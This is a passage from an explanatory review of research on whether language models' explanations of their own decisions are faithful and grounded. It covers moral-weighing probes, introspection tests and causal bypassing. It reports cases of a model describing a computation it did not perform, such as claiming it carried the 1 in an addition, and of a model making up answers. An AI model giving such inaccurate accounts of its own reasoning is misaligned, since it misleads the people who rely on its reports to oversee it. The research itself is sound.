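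Their one intervention inside the network comes close to testing for a weighted sum. They worked out a weight for each type of character from the model's choices between pairs, and calculated which side had the higher total in each of 350,000 scenarios. The model's decisions agreed with this calculation 92.1% of the time. A simple classifier could also predict the winning side from neurons in the second layer with about 95% accuracy. But when the researchers disabled the 45 neurons their search had identified as carrying this information, agreement fell by only 1.2 percentage points. Always guessing the more common side would have been right 77.7% of the time, so these neurons accounted for about a twelfth of the model's agreement beyond guessing.

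Disabling 45 random neurons had almost no effect, so the chosen ones did contribute something. But most of the comparison must happen elsewhere, or other neurons must be able to take over. Even a much larger effect would be weak evidence about language models, which have to separate the considerations themselves. Goel and colleagues' network received them already separated, with a token for each type of character on each side.

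In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded which neurons were most active when a language model answered 54 moral prompts. A tool provided machine-written descriptions of what each neuron responds to, and about 5% of the neurons it listed had descriptions related to ethics. Many of the prompts were trolley problems, in which an intervention saves five people but kills one. Changing the device in these prompts, for example from a lever to a laser, reordered the eight most active neurons somewhat more than changing the people did.

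Dasdan and colleagues observed activations without altering them, and they state that they did not measure whether any neuron contributed to a verdict. Their results therefore do not show that the machinery affected the verdicts more than the people did. The researchers also point out that a neuron with a medical or numerical description can carry morally relevant information, so the figure of 5% does not show that ethics played a small part.

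They describe three other studies that did intervene. In one, Yu and colleagues found directions in several models' activations that corresponded to moral concerns such as care and fairness, and changed the models' outputs by steering along them. This does not show that a model compares one concern with another.

Huang and colleagues looked at activations as well as written moral reasoning. For Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, they had another model divide 100 points among five ethical theories for each step of the reasoning, according to how much the step drew on each theory. Probes predicted this division from the activations with an error 17% to 22% lower than a baseline's that used only the step's position in the reasoning. But the researchers took the activations from the end of each step, after the model had written it, so the probes may have detected only the ethical vocabulary in the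 text.

Huang and colleagues also added a direction to the models' activations that distinguished reasoning that kept to one ethical theory from reasoning that switched between theories. Both models had been slightly more accurate when they kept to one theory. The intervention increased this advantage from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen but eliminated it in Llama. Compression may have caused some of the change, because the altered models ran in a compressed form and the originals did not. In any case, a shift in how a model mixes ethical theories would not show that it weighed the particular considerations in a case.

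### An explanation that contradicts the traced mechanism

Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 is a much clearer case, because Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation. They built a substitute for the network's MLP blocks from 30 million features, units that often respond to one recognisable concept. With this substitute, they traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then checked the results by altering activations in the original model.

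In the path that estimates the sum, a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. In the path that works out the last digit, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Lindsey and colleagues found the same two paths when they traced the answer in the conversation where the model gave its explanation.

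An experiment on another task supports part of this account. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. Other language models do not seem to use the school method either. IAIFI, an American institute for research on AI and physics, summarises a study in which models added numbers by representing them on a helix and manipulating the helix.

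No behavioural test would expose this mismatch, because carrying the 1 also gives 95. Hoffman would call the explanation paramorphic, since it predicts the model's answers but describes a different procedure from the one the model used. The mismatch is obvious here only because carrying is a precise procedure that researchers can look for. "The record outweighed the debt" is much vaguer, so it would be harder to tell whether a traced mechanism contradicted it.

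### The closest cases in a large model

Two other cases in the same paper look more like weighing. In the first, Lindsey and colleagues described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests. They asked the model which one other symptom to check for, and it suggested visual disturbances, a sign of the dangerous pregnancy complication pre-eclampsia. The prompt did not name pre-eclampsia, but features representing it were active. Separate features for the pregnancy, the blood pressure and the other symptoms fed into them. The pregnancy had by far the strongest influence, followed by the blood pressure.

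Features for a rival diagnosis, disorders of the bile ducts and gallbladder, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits that diagnosis.

This case has separate representations, unequal influences and a stage where they meet. But the intervention altered the diagnosis, not the individual symptoms, and the estimates of how much each symptom contributed come from the substitute network, so it is unclear whether a higher blood pressure could have made up for the absence of a headache. Lindsey and colleagues chose a simple case with textbook symptoms. In a less clear-cut case, the model suggested asking a tired and breathless man about chest pain, and wrote that the answer would significantly change the diagnostic approach. The researchers could not tell whether the model had considered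 how likely chest pain was under each possible diagnosis.

The second case concerns whether the model answers at all. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him. Features related to sport made it more likely to name one, but a group of "can't answer" features had a stronger effect. These features seem to be active by default in conversations. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers asked for a paper by a little-known author and activated the known-answer features, the model made up an answer. Stronger activation increased the effect.

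So the effects are graded. Two tendencies compete in the question about Batkin, but in the question about Jordan one of them is largely switched off, which is more like disabling a reason than outweighing it. The interventions also had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

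None of these studies shows all three kinds of evidence together in a large model. The diagnosis study comes closest, and researchers could extend it by weakening the blood pressure features in small steps and measuring how much stronger the other symptoms must be to preserve the diagnosis. A loan decision would probably be harder to trace. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it does not explain how attention heads select the information they bring in. If researchers used such a method and found no comparison between the debt and the record, that would be only weak evidence that the model had not made one.

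## Whether the report comes from the process it describes

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but it had used a different method. Suppose another model did carry the 1, and had learned to give this explanation from ones that people wrote. Its explanation would be true, but the model would have given the same one even if it had used another method.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) calls a report faithful if it matches what the model does, grounded if it arises from the process it describes, and "introspection" only if it is both. By these definitions, the second model's account is faithful but not grounded.

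Grounding matters most when a model changes or faces an unfamiliar situation. Suppose the bank fine-tunes its model to give debt less weight in its decisions. The model's statements about debt should change too if they depend on that weight. If the model is repeating what it learned about lending in general, they will stay the same and become false. Similarly, Morris and Plunkett (2025) argue in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* that training cannot teach a model facts about itself for every situation, but a grounded report could remain accurate in situations that training never covered.

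### How an ungrounded report can be accurate

Common sense may shape the decision and the report separately. Atkinson and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of five sizes. Before any fine-tuning, all but the smallest reported their preferences more accurately than chance. The researchers suggest that common sense guided both the choices and the reports.

A model can also infer its explanation from the text in its context, as another model could if given the same application and recommendation.

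Researchers try to exclude such explanations by changing something inside a model and checking whether its report changes to match. Morris and Plunkett point out that the change may reach the report by a route that does not pass through the state the model is reporting. They call this causal bypassing, and give three examples:

- Fine-tuning makes a model risk-seeking and also leaves it with the stored fact "I am risk-seeking". If the model somehow stopped seeking risks, it would still say that it sought them.
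- A hint in the prompt changes the model's answer and also leads the model to mention the hint, but the model would have mentioned it even without using it.
- Researchers add activations that represent bread. The model says it is thinking about bread only because the added activations make it talk about bread.

People can be right about themselves in the same way. Someone who has read that people judge risks by how easily examples come to mind may correctly say that she judged a risk that way, without having noticed herself doing it.

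Causal bypassing could also explain how GPT-4o came to report the random preferences that researchers had taught it. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning the model on choices may, as a side effect, have taught it to give matching reports without introspecting.

### Privileged access and second-order computation

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test must meet two conditions to show introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, meaning the input alone must not be enough to produce the report. The second is second-order computation, meaning the model must produce the report from a representation of another of its own representations, such as a representation of having guessed an answer or of something having altered its activations.

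Singh and colleagues do not think privileged access is enough for introspection, because everything a language model does depends on its internal states. A model that classes a film review as positive uses its activations to do so, but nobody concludes that it has introspected on them. They compare the difference between using internal states and introspecting on them to a difference between computer programs. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

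They also describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could detect tampering reliably, and tampering would cause its reports, but nothing in it represents the activations as activations. A loan explanation could work the same way. Activations that represent a clean record might directly make the model more likely to write "the record counted for more", without anything in the model representing the record's influence on the decision.

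### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested privileged access by comparing how well models predict themselves and each other. They asked a model, for example, whether its continuation of a number sequence would be even or odd, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They then gave it the original task in a separate conversation to see what it did.

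Before training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 30,000 correct predictions. On tasks outside the training data, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The researchers also trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same number of examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour about 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model. If the examples had contained all the useful information, the two models should have predicted equally well. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further fine-tuning, its predictions followed the new behaviour, as grounded reports should.

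Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might do this by self-simulation. Before writing anything, it would compute the answer it would give and then extract the property in question. The bank's model could predict in the same way whether it would refuse an applicant with more debt. Its prediction would be based on the process that makes its decisions, but would not reveal why it would refuse her. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation gives a model privileged access, but deny that it requires second-order computation.

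The ability was also narrow. The models struggled to predict longer outputs, such as stories, and the training did not help with related tasks that required self-knowledge. Models without such training seem to be poor at self-simulation, since they often failed to find the smallest change that would reverse their own answers.

A model's advantage in predicting itself may have a simpler explanation than introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that models with different training data or built-in tendencies may find different behaviour easy to predict. GPT-4o might then have predicted Llama badly because Llama's answers seemed unnatural to it. According to Atkinson and colleagues, the paper found that similarity between models explained most of models' advantage in reporting their own judgements about language.

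*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter comparison. As Singh and colleagues describe it, a model's report must be more reliable than anything an outsider could produce with equal or less computation. Reports of random preferences may not pass this test, because an outsider can estimate a model's preference weights from a few dozen of its choices, which is how the experimenters measured them.

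### What a classifier can predict from the input alone

Singh and colleagues applied their control to two other studies. In one, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's activations on sentences about right and wrong actions, such as telling a baby that you love her or that you hate her. They sorted the sentences into two groups by how strongly the activations pointed in a chosen direction. They then showed the model some sentences labeled by group and asked it to label new ones. It often succeeded, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

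Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same task, using only the numbers that represent each token before any layer has processed it. The classifiers therefore had no access to the activations that defined the groups, but they still did as well as the model or better. In another control, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels they used to find the direction, so that it no longer matched any obvious meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the larger group. The model had probably been sorting sentences by whether they described wrongdoing.

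The other study, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), concerned conflicts between what a model has learned and what its prompt says, such as a prompt asserting that Rome is the capital of France. Models had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly their own activations represented the true answer and the false one. The classifiers received only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the rest of the prompt.

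| Predictor | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 46% | 54% |
| Classifier for Llama | 50% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier for Gemma | 57% | 50% |

The models had therefore done nothing that required access to their activations. Singh and colleagues suggest that the classifiers relied on simple facts such as how common each name is. They don't claim that every test of this kind must fail, and their classifiers don't refute Binder and colleagues, who used a different design. But the same control would be useful for testing stated weighings. If a simple classifier can predict from the application alone which consideration will be given the most weight in the bank model's statement, that statement is no evidence of privileged access, even if it is correct.

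### Detecting an injected thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" into them and asked whether they noticed any. On some trials he added activations representing a concept, such as text in capital letters. According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection about 20% of the time, and less sophisticated models did much worse. They rarely reported an injection when there was none.

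Morris and Plunkett initially thought that only this experiment effectively ruled out causal bypassing. Activations for capital letters have nothing to do with tampering, so it is hard to see how injecting them could directly make a model report tampering. This reasoning covers only the model's claim that there was an injection. If the model also names the concept, the injected activations may have directly made it talk about that concept.

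A commenter on Morris and Plunkett's post disagreed. He imagined a playwright who has bet that she can work the word "aardvark" into a play about brain surgery. She writes a scene in which a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether he feels anything, and the patient answers, "Yes, I see an aardvark." Injecting a concept might similarly make a model more likely to give answers that let it mention the concept, such as "yes, I detect a thought." Lindsey then reportedly changed the prompt so that the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and got similar results. Morris and Plunkett added a note that the original experiment might not avoid the problem.

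*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) found that models could detect injections under a variety of prompts with no false alarms. Models did this best when responding as the assistant that developers train them to be, which suggests that the ability comes mainly from this later training rather than from pretraining.

Singh and colleagues question what the models detect. In Lindsey's experiment, every trial with altered activations was also unusual, so a model that detected only that something was odd would have given the same answers. Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept but don't alter its activations.

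Gemma 3 27B never reported an injection on ordinary trials. It reported one on 10.9% of trials with a real injection, but on 48.5% of trials with the gaslight prompt. The higher rate may be because the model could only answer that there had or had not been an injection. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer, that the prompt had manipulated the model. Llama 3.1 70B, which had done well with two options, then performed near chance, and none of the models reliably distinguished injections from manipulative prompts.

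One set of results is less clear-cut. With a different wording of the three-option prompt, Llama 3.1 70B attributed real injections to the prompt almost as often as it identified them correctly (37.6% against 40.2%). But it reported an injection on only 17.3% of gaslight trials and 11.7% of ordinary ones, so its answers carried some information about injections. The rates varied widely between concepts, and the researchers had picked the layer and injection strength at which the model did best. They could not repeat the original experiment on Claude because outsiders have no access to its activations.

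Singh and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown strong introspection in language models, not that models lack it. Even if a model had distinguished injections from prompts, that would not have proved strong introspection, since the model could have learned the typical signs of each. A model that reliably detected tampering might still be unable to detect how much an applicant's debt had affected an ordinary decision.

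### Whether useful reports need strong introspection

Other researchers define introspection by what it does. According to *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, Comsa and Shanahan require only that a report accurately describe an internal state and that a causal process link the two. They don't require a representation of a representation.

In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li proposes a three-part definition for people who want models to explain themselves. A model's descriptions of itself must match its behaviour or internal mechanisms. Changing either the description or the behaviour should lead to a matching change in the other. The model must also describe itself better than another model could with the same resources.

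Li imagines a model that diagnoses acid reflux partly because the user suggested it. The model should say that the suggestion influenced it, and if developers then train it to resist suggestions, its explanations should change to match. She also wants training a model to say it ignores suggestions to make it more likely to ignore them. Training in both directions could make the model's descriptions more accurate and its behaviour easier to describe.

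Singh and colleagues do not really dispute this. They acknowledge that the researchers they criticise define introspection functionally, and they object mainly to the stronger claims that a phrase like "introspective awareness" suggests. A loan officer also does not need the model to perform second-order computation, as long as the model's account of its reasons changes whenever those reasons change.

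Still, a report caused directly by a representation could mislead the loan officer. Suppose activations for a high debt directly make the model write that debt was a serious concern. The model would write this even when an applicant's clean record had stopped the debt from affecting the decision. Its report would depend on whether it had represented the debt, but the loan officer wants to know whether the debt influenced the decision. To find such errors, researchers would need cases in which the model strongly represents a consideration that has no effect on its decision. Singh and colleagues recommend the same kind of test for the rule that wrongly classifies large activations as tampering.

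### Learning to explain one's own computations

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model learns to explain itself more easily than to explain another model. The researchers trained several models to explain Llama 3.1 8B. In the main task, the explainer had to describe what kind of text activates one of Llama's features. For a feature that responds to Tokyo, Paris and New York, a good answer would be "city names". The researchers inserted the numbers that represent the feature into the explainer's input as if they were a token.

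The table shows scores out of 100 on two versions of this task. For features, a judging model compared each description with a reference description. For whole activations, which the explainers had not seen in training, the score is 100 times the correlation between the activity a description predicts and the real activity.

| Explainer | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the model itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
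| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with help matching activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Llama 3.1 8B explained itself better than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B could explain it. It needed only 0.8% of the training data to match the method in the last row. Li and colleagues also found that models had an advantage in predicting how their own answers would change if somebody altered their activations or removed words from the prompt. Predicting the effect of removed words is the closest of these tasks to saying whether a consideration made a difference.

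But Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, explained features just as well as Llama 3.1 8B. The 70B model also improved greatly when the researchers first trained it to translate the smaller model's activations into its own. The advantage therefore seems to come from using a similar internal code rather than from being the same model. Singh and colleagues raise this objection too and attribute the advantage to the models' architecture.

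The advantage is still useful because it could let a developer get good explanations with less training. But the researchers gave the explainer the activations it had to describe, and they kept the model it was explaining fixed. A model that can describe its own activations when given them may not use them when it explains a loan decision.

### When accurate reports emerge in training

To look for grounding inside a network, Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with random preferences for 100 characters, but used models whose internals they could examine.

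The researchers trained adapters, which are small sets of extra numbers that change what a network's layers compute while the original network stays fixed. Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters all learned to choose well. But their reports became less accurate as training began, and only the 32-billion-parameter model's reports recovered. The table compares two checkpoints (copies saved during training) of that model.

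| Checkpoint | Correlation of choices with the taught preferences | Correlation of reports with choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the early checkpoint, the model already chose well but could barely describe its preferences. By the later one, its choices had improved a little and its reports enormously, although nobody had trained it to report. A model can evidently learn a preference before it can describe it accurately. This alone doesn't rule out causal bypassing, since further training could have added a separate self-description.

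The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative scores, so they tended to report the opposite of what they preferred. Atkinson and colleagues cannot explain this. A model that knew nothing about its random preferences would score about zero, so information about the preferences must have reached the reports somehow. This suggests that a process can influence a report and still produce a false one.

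When the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter model reason before it answered, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. They ran this check only once. The result may mean that the early checkpoint could reason its way to its preferences, for example by imagining choices, before it could state them immediately.

### Where the network stores its preferences

To find out what had changed between the two checkpoints, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from more and more layers, starting at one end of the 64-layer network, and tracked when the choices and reports got worse. They then repeated this from the other end. The important layers came five or six layers earlier in the accurate checkpoint than in the inaccurate one.

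They suggest that the network already has machinery for putting stored information into words, which can use a preference only if an early enough layer supplies it. To test this, they used the 14-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers and had not learned to report accurately when they trained all of them. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate. When they trained only later layers, the correlation between its reports and its choices was near zero or negative. So the improvement depended on which layers they trained, not just on training fewer of them.

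Results from Google's Gemma 4 partly matched those from Qwen3. An adapter that produced accurate reports again relied on earlier layers, and accurate reports appeared only in the 31-billion-parameter version. But while Qwen3's reports became accurate late in training, the accuracy of Gemma 4's reports either rose along with the quality of its choices or stayed low.

### Comparing the causes of choices and reports

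If a report is grounded, the parts of the network that produce it should overlap with the parts that produce the choice. Researchers could look for overlap by switching off one part at a time and measuring how much each output changes, but an adapter has far too many parts for this to be practical. Atkinson and colleagues used a quicker approximation called attribution patching:

1. They turned the whole adapter up from off to fully on in seven steps.
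2. At each step, they calculated how much a tiny change in each part's output would alter the model's prediction.
3. They multiplied this by the size of the part's output and averaged over the steps, which gave every part a score for its importance.
4. They did this once for choices and once for reports, and compared the two lists of scores.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks and around 0 if the two lists are unrelated.

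For this test, the researchers trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each on the choices of a single new character. One adapter in each pair was added to the early checkpoint and the other to the later one, and their training was otherwise identical. The researchers kept only pairs in which both adapters chose well but the correlation for their reports was below 0.3 for one and above 0.9 for the other.

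The average similarity was 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). In the models with accurate reports, layer 38 mattered most for both choices and reports. In the others, layer 38 mattered most for reports, but layer 49 mattered most for choices. Layer 38 runs before layer 49, so it can't use anything layer 49 adds on the same token.

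Attribution scores only estimate what an intervention would do, so Atkinson and colleagues also intervened directly. They ranked an adapter's matrices (its tables of numbers) by importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. In the accurate models, they needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the effect. This is good evidence that choices and accurate reports depended on many of the same numbers.

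The researchers did not need to understand the reports to do any of this. In principle, they could test a model that described its preferences in an unfamiliar language, or one whose claims nobody could check against its behaviour.

### How far this evidence goes

The test separates groups of models much better than it separates individual ones. The accurate models' similarity scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so many were close to the inaccurate models' scores. If both groups' scores were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen accurate model would score higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 82% of the time. Atkinson and colleagues treat a high score as sufficient evidence that a model's reports are accurate, but a low score as only weak evidence that they aren't. They suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which reports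 its preferences correctly by some ungrounded route.

Longer training might also explain the difference between the groups, since every accurate model used the later checkpoint and every inaccurate one used the early checkpoint. The extra training could have increased the overlap for reasons unrelated to grounding. Atkinson and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the 100 original characters within the early checkpoint. Characters whose preferences the model reported more accurately tended to have higher similarity scores. But the correlation was only 0.197, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.375, and the researchers call it no more than a sign of life.

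The preferences were also much simpler than most reasons for a decision. They were weighted sums of five attributes, which the researchers had chosen and taught through adapters. Nobody knows whether the same overlap would appear for preferences a model acquires in ordinary training, or for considerations whose weight depends on context.

Even the grounded reports described a standing preference, not a particular decision. The model gave them in separate conversations, without stating a choice. The choices and reports both seem to draw on stored information about what a character likes. Similarly, the bank's model could have a grounded answer about whether repayment history usually matters more to it than debt, and still be guessing when it explains why it approved one applicant.

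To test a model's explanation of a single approval, researchers could reduce the influence of debt while the model forms its recommendation, leaving the application and any stored preferences unchanged. They should pick an applicant whom the model approves either way, so that its answer doesn't reveal the change. If the model still wrote that her debt was a serious concern but her record outweighed it, its explanation would not depend on how much the debt had influenced the recommendation.
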